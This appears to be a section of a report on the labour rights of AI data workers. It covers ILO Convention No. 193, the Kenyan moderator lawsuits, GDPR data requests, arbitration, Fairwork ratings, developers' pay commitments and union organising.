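On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding global standard for platform work. The conference is the annual assembly of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and the United Kingdom abstained. Human Rights Watch lists data labelling among the kinds of work covered.

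The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) protects some rights regardless of employment status, including collective bargaining and a safe workplace. It also requires countries to classify workers correctly, based mainly on the facts of the work and pay. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that this stops a contract's wording from deciding a worker's status. De Stefano is a law professor who assisted the workers' side during the negotiations, and other lawyers may judge the text's compromises less favorably.

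Protection for contractors is weakest on pay. Employees must receive at least any applicable minimum wage, but countries only have to "give consideration" to a similar guarantee for everyone else. An annotator who really is self-employed gains a right to prompt payment of the amount agreed in the contract, but not to a minimum rate.

Workers also gain rights against automated decisions. A vendor that automatically refuses to pay for a task or closes an account would have to offer a review with appropriate human involvement. Countries can take employment status into account when they set the details. They must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, which a vendor might cite when a worker asks how it produced a quality score.

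The convention binds a country only after that country ratifies it. It takes effect 12 months after two countries have ratified it, so it can't be in force anywhere before June 2027. Governments have to put it before their legislatures or other competent authorities within a year, but according to AlgeriaTech, even those that voted for it can decline to ratify it. *Mauritius*, a September 2026 report by the union federation BWI, describes unions there still pressing the government to ratify it. The negotiators also ran out of time to finish a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance.

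The convention can apply to American vendors despite American opposition, because a country that ratifies it must apply the rules to platforms that operate there and to people who work there. If France ratified it, for example, the convention would protect the chemist in Lyon even though Mercor is based in California.

### Can workers sue the client company?

A worker may want to sue the client as well as the vendor, because vendors depend on their clients' budgets and instructions. Moderators in Kenya have made the most progress in suing a client. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. More than 180 other moderators sued in 2023 over the loss of their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it is a foreign company that had not hired the moderators.

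Kenya's employment court rejected this argument in 2023. In an interim ruling in the second case, it also described Meta as the moderators' principal employer. The Court of Appeal confirmed in September 2024 that both cases could go ahead against Meta. These decisions concerned whether Meta had to answer the claims and did not establish that it owes the moderators anything. Four years after Motaung sued, Pidoux and colleagues described the legal challenges as ongoing.

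The moderators didn't write reasoning data, but they worked under a similar chain of companies. An AI developer may decide what a rubric must contain, which answers to reject and when the project ends, while the vendor signs the contracts. If the Kenyan courts ultimately hold Meta responsible, lawyers for annotators could make the same argument about an AI developer. However, a Kenyan judgment wouldn't bind courts elsewhere. A developer that leaves recruitment, supervision and pay to its vendor would also have a stronger defence than one that manages the workers itself.

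### Using data protection law to get documents

To prove how a company treated them, workers often need documents that only the company has. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain such documents using the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation normally has one month to reply, plus two more in complex cases.

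Five former workers sent data requests between November 2024 and March 2025. Three in Kenya wrote to Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company, and two in Nigeria wrote to Sama, which has offices in the Netherlands. The workers first listed the data they knew the companies had collected, then asked for it by category and followed up when something was missing.

The two companies responded very differently. Sama sent files on everything from recruitment to performance, though one person's first copy of a confidentiality agreement lacked a page with eight of its 17 clauses. Teleperformance made people use an online form that couldn't handle two kinds of request at once, and one of its replies contained a broken link. The company told one worker that Kenyan law required it to keep employment data for five years, but told another that it had deleted attendance records, appraisals and other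 files after 12 or 20 months. Workers who may need such records are evidently better off asking for them early.

Four of the five received a contract or letter of appointment, and the documents support several of the moderators' complaints:

- **Job titles.** Teleperformance called two people customer service representatives, although both moderated content. One says the company had described the job as translation.
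- **Length.** One Teleperformance contract lasted three months. Sama renewed one person's contract for a week, then for three months.
- **Pay.** The two Teleperformance workers earned 30,000 and 36,000 shillings a month, the lower of which is about $230. Bonuses could add up to 20%, but the contracts didn't state the targets.
- **Secrecy.** Sama's confidentiality agreements continue for five years after the job ends and cover information about employees and the company's operations.

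The secrecy clause could discourage former colleagues from giving evidence about hours or targets, even where the law would allow it. Tighanimine and colleagues also found that the contracts gave no warning about traumatic material.

Five people are too few to show what is typical, and these five are public campaigners who took part as researchers. The contracts are still stronger evidence than survey answers given from memory, because the companies wrote them. The legal basis is less secure. Tighanimine and colleagues say that the GDPR applies whenever an organisation processes personal data that flows into or out of the EU, but the regulation refers to organisations' activities through an establishment in the EU, or to certain dealings with people located there. The argument is therefore fairly strong for a company headquartered in Paris and weaker for an American vendor with no European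 office. Both companies replied, so no court had to decide whether the GDPR applied.

Expert annotators in the EU have stronger legal protection. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Outlier with authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. The complaints challenge Outlier's screen monitoring and biometric identity checks, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Scale replied the next day that it discloses these practices and that contributors agree to them.

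Telling workers about monitoring and getting their agreement may not be enough, because European regulators have long doubted that workers can freely consent if refusing would cost them the job. Scale could still argue that it needs some of the data to prevent fraud. If it lost, the maximum fine for the most serious violations would be €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Four percent of Scale's 2024 revenue is about $35 million, nearly three times the Californian settlement. Any fine would go to the state, and workers would have to claim compensation separately.

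### Claims that cross borders and pass through several companies

Someone who works across a border first has to establish which country's law applies. The Scale settlement pays only people who lived in California, so a person who did identical tasks from Texas or Nairobi gets nothing. Under Convention No. 193, the law of the place of work should "preferably" govern the contract, but the convention allows exceptions and takes the contract's terms into account.

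British law has an intermediate category, "worker", for people who are entitled to the minimum wage without being full employees. The UK Supreme Court put Uber's drivers in this category in 2021. John, the British worker whom AlgorithmWatch interviewed, might have a similar claim against Outlier for 12 hours of unpaid training. But he would have to sue a foreign company to recover $180, and might have to collect the money abroad.

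Subcontracting adds another difficulty, because each company can say another was responsible. A person who rates answers for Google may have a contract with a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic. The convention requires countries to divide responsibilities between platforms and intermediaries, but it sets no equivalent duties for the client that orders the work. It also defines platforms by their use of automated decision-making, so an outsourcing firm that relies on human managers, as many do in Africa, might fall outside it and be subject only to ordinary national labour law.

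### Arbitration and the cost of a claim

A class action can make small claims worth bringing. If 10,000 people each had John's claim for $180, they could sue together for $1.8 million, enough to interest a law firm. An arbitration clause can prevent this. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2019, in *Lamps Plus v. Varela*, that people can't arbitrate as a class without an affirmative basis in the contract, and silence or ambiguity isn't enough (Horton, 2026). A vendor that drafts its own contracts can easily leave out class proceedings, so each worker has to find a lawyer for a claim of a few hundred dollars. Mercor has asked a Texas judge to send one misclassification case to arbitration.

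California's Private Attorneys General Act offers a partial way around arbitration clauses by letting employees sue for penalties on the state's behalf. *DMCAR Trend #10*, by Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers, explains that a worker who must arbitrate an individual claim can return to court afterwards with the claims about other workers. The worker must first show that the company broke the law in their own case. Most of the penalties go to the state, and contractors must prove they are employees before they can use the act.

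Public authorities can go to court without the workers' consent, and SHRM's *Uber and Lyft May Not Compel Arbitration of Claims Brought by State* reports that arbitration clauses can't block the authorities' claims. San Francisco sued WorkWhile, a staffing platform outside the data industry, in June 2024. According to San Francisco City Attorney's *Chiu secures $1 million settlement for workers misclassified by WorkWhile*, the company must now pay $1 million and treat all its Californian workers except drivers as employees. The payment is far smaller than Scale's settlement, but the court order also changes the status of future workers. A similar order against a data vendor would probably help annotators more than another payment for past work, but a public authority would have to be willing to spend time and money on the case, and the federal Department of Labor has already dropped its investigation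 of Scale.

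## What have companies, standard-setters and unions done to improve the work?

Some AI developers promise decent pay to the people who produce their data, two independent organisations have published standards, and workers have formed unions and associations. These efforts have produced clearer contracts and safer procedures, but few lasting gains in pay or job security. They mostly concern labellers, raters and moderators, and only partly cover the experts who write reasoning data.

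The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI developers, writes guidelines for buyers of data work. Fairwork, which began as a research project in Oxford and Berlin, assesses companies and now also certifies them.

| Measure | Who checks it | What follows a breach | Does it reach subcontracted workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' promises | The developer | The developer can enforce a vendor's contract, but outsiders rarely hear of it | Yes, if vendors' contracts include the promise |
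| Partnership on AI guidelines | The developer that adopts them | They set no penalty | Yes, they are written for outsourced work |
| Fairwork ratings | Researchers, using evidence from managers and workers | A lower published score | Only at the vendor or platform assessed |
| Fairwork certification | Fairwork | A binding plan to correct faults, and possible loss of the certificate | Yes, within the certified project |
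| Unions and associations | Their members | Publicity, complaints and lawsuits | Yes, but developers seldom bargain with them |

### What developers promise

Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models says its contracts require vendors to pay data workers at least a local living wage, which is enough for a basic but decent life. In its GPT-4 documentation from the same year, OpenAI promises annotators a market wage, the right to refuse unpleasant tasks and a way to report problems. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) says the company works only with platforms that share its belief in fair and ethical pay and follow its wellness standards.

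Google's promise is the most specific, because anyone with a vendor's pay records could compare them with a published living-wage estimate. A vendor can meet a promise of market wages by paying whatever its competitors pay, and "fair and ethical" doesn't specify an amount. Outsiders can't verify any of these promises without pay records. Chalkidis also found that recent model documents disclose less about human feedback than earlier ones, so a promise from 2023 is weak evidence of what happens now.

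Developers have many suppliers to supervise. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinationals, used public information to link Amazon to 18 data firms and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. Some of those firms use subcontractors.

A developer can also withdraw protections it has introduced. In 2019 Google began requiring its American suppliers to pay workers at least $15 an hour and provide health insurance. It dropped the requirement in 2024, saying it wanted to remove doubt about whether it was those workers' employer. American labour law can discourage such requirements, because the more closely a developer regulates its vendors' working conditions, the easier it may be for a union to argue that the developer has to bargain.

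### The Partnership on AI's five guidelines

The guidelines cover a data project from its budget to its final feedback:

1. **Pay at least the local living wage.** The rate must allow for training, reading instructions and checking the work. Buyers should pay for all completed work, except in cases of obvious abuse or fraud.
2. **Run a pilot.** A small trial with representative workers tests the instructions, the tools and the time each task takes.
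3. **Choose suitable workers.** Requirements should be clear and relevant to the task. For difficult work, keeping the same people may improve both the data and their satisfaction.
4. **Give clear instructions.** These should normally include correct and incorrect examples, with practice tasks for harder projects.
5. **Let workers communicate with the team.** They need a way to ask questions, report problems and contest rejected work, and the team should ask for their feedback.

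The pay rule includes a warning against basing a rate on the median time. Suppose the living wage is $20 an hour, and five people in a pilot need 30, 35, 40, 50 and 60 minutes for a task. A rate based on the median of 40 minutes would be $13.33 per task, so the two slowest would earn only $16 and $13.33 an hour. At $20 per task, everyone would earn at least the living wage.

A living wage doesn't help a lawyer who already earns $200 an hour, but the other rules are relevant to experts too. Under one of them, buyers should keep tracking how long tasks take and adjust targets and pay to match. Such a rule could have helped Mercor's retail expert, whose target time fell from eight hours to three and a half.

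DeepMind helped develop the guidelines and adopted them across the organisation. *Implementing Responsible Data Enrichment Practices at DeepMind*, a November 2022 case study by Jindal, describes a two-page guide, a table for comparing vendors, a list of local living wages and a revised ethics review. Research teams now submit an application explaining how they will set up a data project. They told Jindal that the process felt efficient and made them think harder about the workers. Their responses are encouraging but can't show whether workers' pay rose.

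The Partnership on AI has since tried to make such commitments easier to check. *Protecting AI's Essential Workers* introduced draft questions for developers to ask vendors and a template for public reports. The *Transparency Template* (2024) asks what share of workers a company hires directly or through contractors, managed services and platforms, how it verifies their pay, and whether suspended workers can appeal. Published answers would fill many of the gaps in today's model reports. However, the Partnership feared imposing an arbitrary ceiling, so the draft vendor questions don't specify expected answers or types of evidence, and a vendor could answer them all while still paying workers badly.

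### What has changed inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. Only a handful covered outside annotators. In the early studies of this group, developers often treated annotation as low-status work and left it to vendors with little oversight. In more recent ones, some teams had revised pay, offered mental-health support or improved communication between engineers and annotators.

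Annotators still had few ways to object to guidelines that might build bias into the data, and tight deadlines and intermediaries kept them away from the developers' teams. The review recommends protected channels for raising concerns. Someone writing medical rubrics could use such a channel to report that a criterion is unsafe without risking their next project.

The evidence of progress comes mostly from developers' staff, because the review left out studies that covered only crowdworkers. Its search ended in August 2025, and most of the studies do not focus on generative AI. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, but the group is critical of the industry and warns of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adds policies and committees without changing what it does.

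### How Fairwork scores a company

Fairwork scores companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, with up to two points for each. A company can earn the second point only if it has the first. For pay at a data-labelling office, the first point requires the minimum wage for all hours worked, and the second requires a living wage.

Fairwork researchers combine public information, documents from managers and accounts from workers. Other reviewers score the evidence independently. The company then sees a provisional score and can send more evidence or change its policies before the score becomes final. Fairwork withholds a point when it lacks sufficient proof, which can happen because the company fell short or because it didn't cooperate.

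These are the 2025 scores for several firms that handle AI data:

| Company | What Fairwork assessed | Total out of 10 | Pay points out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | Online platform | 5 | 1 |
| Appen | Office in the Philippines | 4 | 1 |
| Sama | Offices in Kenya and Uganda | 3 | 1 |
| Appen | Online platform | 3 | 0 |
| Remotasks | Online platform | 2 | 0 |
| Clickworker | Online platform | 1 | 1 |
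| Amazon Mechanical Turk | Online platform | 0 | 0 |

The rules for scoring platforms and offices differ slightly, so small differences between their scores mean little. The platform scores come from Fairwork (2025), which studied 16 companies and used survey answers from 776 workers in 100 countries. It did not rate Mercor, Surge's DataAnnotation or Scale's Outlier, so its scores are weak evidence about expert work.

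The platforms made 56 changes between July 2023 and the 2025 report, up from 17 in the previous round. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, rose from 1 point to 8 after making 14 changes to its terms of service. Better terms can protect workers, but such a fast rise mostly shows that the rules improved, and it takes longer to find out whether clients follow them.

### Do the improvements last?

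Sama is the best test of company efforts, because Fairwork (2025) reassessed it two years after its first assessment. In 2023 Sama initially scored 0, then reached 5 after 24 changes and commitments. In the follow-up, Fairwork could not confirm seven of them, and Sama's score fell to 3.

The drop may reflect stricter scoring rather than worse conditions, because in 2025 Fairwork stopped giving points for promises that had not yet led to real improvements. It found that contracts now matched the length of projects more closely and that Sama had stopped using invasive screen-monitoring software. But Sama had not kept its promise to make one-year contracts the default, and its calculation of a living wage left out the cost of feeding dependants. The minimum monthly salary in Kenya rose by only 2.3%, to 30,805 shillings (about $238).

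Sama also refused researchers access to its offices and did not approve a company-wide survey. Fairwork instead found 32 workers through unions, other contacts and social media. Some described pressure to work unpaid overtime and feared losing their next contract if they complained. Sama responded by changing its overtime policy to count compulsory meetings and corrections as paid time. Fairwork accepted this as enough for the minimum-wage point, although managers may not follow the new policy.

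Appen cooperated more fully, allowing a site visit and a survey at its Philippine office, where about 1,400 people did data work. Fairwork (2025) recorded 15 changes at the company. Content moderators gained ten extra days of paid leave a year, and Appen stopped using the tracking program Time Doctor. It also removed trade union membership from the data its privacy notice said it collected. But Appen could still send workers home without pay when a client had no work.

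Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) covers Tinkogroup, an Estonian company with about 55 contractors, mostly in Ukraine. The company made 15 changes, including adding rules on distressing content and ending its 10% cap on pay rises. But average earnings, about 17,000 hryvnias ($387) a month, remained below living-wage estimates, and contractors had no paid leave.

Fairwork recorded 52 changes or commitments across the three companies. It could not confirm that any of them paid a living wage, and none offered long-serving workers permanent contracts. Outside assessment seems good at getting companies to rewrite policies, which costs little, but much less effective at getting them to make changes that would raise the wage bill or commit them to keeping staff.

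Fairwork's certification tries to address this by assessing the developer or other firm that orders the work. The firm must give Fairwork access to its suppliers and their workers, then correct problems by agreed deadlines. The entry-level certificate lasts 12 months. But certification covers a defined project, so a developer could certify one well-run project and leave its other vendors unexamined. It covers data annotation but usually excludes specialised technical engineering, which might leave out programmers who build RL environments.

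The public may also learn less under the new system. Fairwork keeps audit reports confidential unless the company publishes them, and its report on Tinkogroup contains no score. Deng and colleagues point out that outside evaluators are not truly independent when a company commissions their work on its own terms. Regular public scores would make it easier to see whether a certified company's practices had worsened.

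### What workers' organisations have achieved

The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, admits both Google's employees and its contractors' staff, and had more than 1,400 members in 2023. In January 2023, after the union campaigned for the raters who check Google's search results and advertisements, pay for thousands of raters at an Appen subsidiary rose from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14. Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024.

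Getting Google to bargain has been harder. In 2023, YouTube Music workers in Texas employed by the outsourcing company Cognizant voted 41 to 0 for the union. Federal labour officials ordered Google to negotiate alongside Cognizant, but Google contested the order, and the workers lost their positions when the contract ended in early 2024. Raters and annotators face the same risk of winning a union vote and then losing their jobs, although these workers were not training language models.

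Kenya's Data Labelers Association had about 800 members by October 2025, while Sama alone employed more than 3,000 people in the country. The Kenyan movement's results so far are mostly legal and political. Its members have taken part in the lawsuits against Sama and Meta, and another 35 workers have challenged a draft law that could limit outsourcing firms' liability. Sama now has a policy that recognises the right to join a union, but by October 2025 it had not recognised an independent workers' body or begun collective bargaining.

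These groups have also made independent research possible. Kenyan workers' networks supplied the participants for two of the surveys of pay and conditions and helped Fairwork reach Sama's staff after the company refused access.

The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators brings together unions from several countries. It was launched in Nairobi in April 2025 with the international federation UNI Global Union. UNI recommends that moderators keep access to mental-health support for at least two years after leaving. Fairwork used this standard to criticise Appen, which offered two weeks of access. The alliance can't impose its standards on employers, but national unions can use them in negotiations.

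### Why expert annotators are harder to organise

Experts who write rubrics for the same model may live in different countries and never learn each other's names, so it is harder for them to organise than for moderators who share an office in Nairobi and can compare payslips after a shift. Many of these experts don't know which developer they work for, so they can't organise around a common client as Google's raters have. The vendor also controls the channels they use to talk to each other, and Mercor removed most of these when it moved thousands of people to a lower-paid project.

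Confidentiality agreements make this worse. An expert who wants to compare pay or time limits may not know which details the agreement covers, and asking a lawyer could cost more than the project pays. AWU-CWA and TechEquity call for workers to be able to act together without fear of breaking restrictive agreements.

Experts also have different interests. A surgeon who writes rubrics on the side can leave, while a screenwriter with no other income may be afraid to complain. Most of these experts are contractors, who lack the legal protection that American employees have when they organise. Projects can also end within days, before anyone has time to recruit union members.

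Experts have an advantage over most labellers because many already belong to a professional body or union. A medical association or writers' guild could publish standard contract terms, collect complaints anonymously or advise members on confidentiality clauses without having to find every annotator on a project or win a union vote at a vendor.

### Would higher costs drive the work away?

Outsourcing employers often argue that if they raised pay, clients would move the work to cheaper countries or replace people with synthetic data. The threat is easy to believe when clients can end a contract at short notice. It also matters to governments such as Kenya's, whose president has promised a million jobs in digital services.

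Tasks such as drawing boxes around cars are the easiest to move abroad, because people can learn them almost anywhere. Work that depends on local knowledge is harder to move. Google's vendors still employ raters in the United States, although some Egyptian platform workers earn little more than a dollar an hour. The raters' pay rise may have influenced Google's later decision to leave Appen, but it did not drive rating work out of the country. The 2025 survey still found Americans doing this work through other vendors, at a median of $15 an hour.

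For expert tasks, pay can be a modest part of the total cost. Suppose an RL task costs a developer $1,000 and two-thirds of that goes to the expert, roughly the share of Mercor's revenue that its contractors receive. Raising the expert's pay by 20% would add about $130. If the developer also spends $2,400 on computing power for the task, as Mechanize estimates, the total cost would rise by only about 4%. If computing cost half as much, the increase would be about 6%.

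Synthetic data is a more serious threat, but low pay does little to protect workers from it. Developers switched from people to models for writing traces and step labels largely because models could produce more of them, often with better results. They still pay experts where models miss important requirements, and a pay rise of a few per cent is unlikely to change that.

If only one vendor raises pay, it can lose its contract to a cheaper rival. If a developer required all its vendors to pay workers the same minimum rate and checked their payrolls, the vendors could no longer undercut each other by paying less than that rate.
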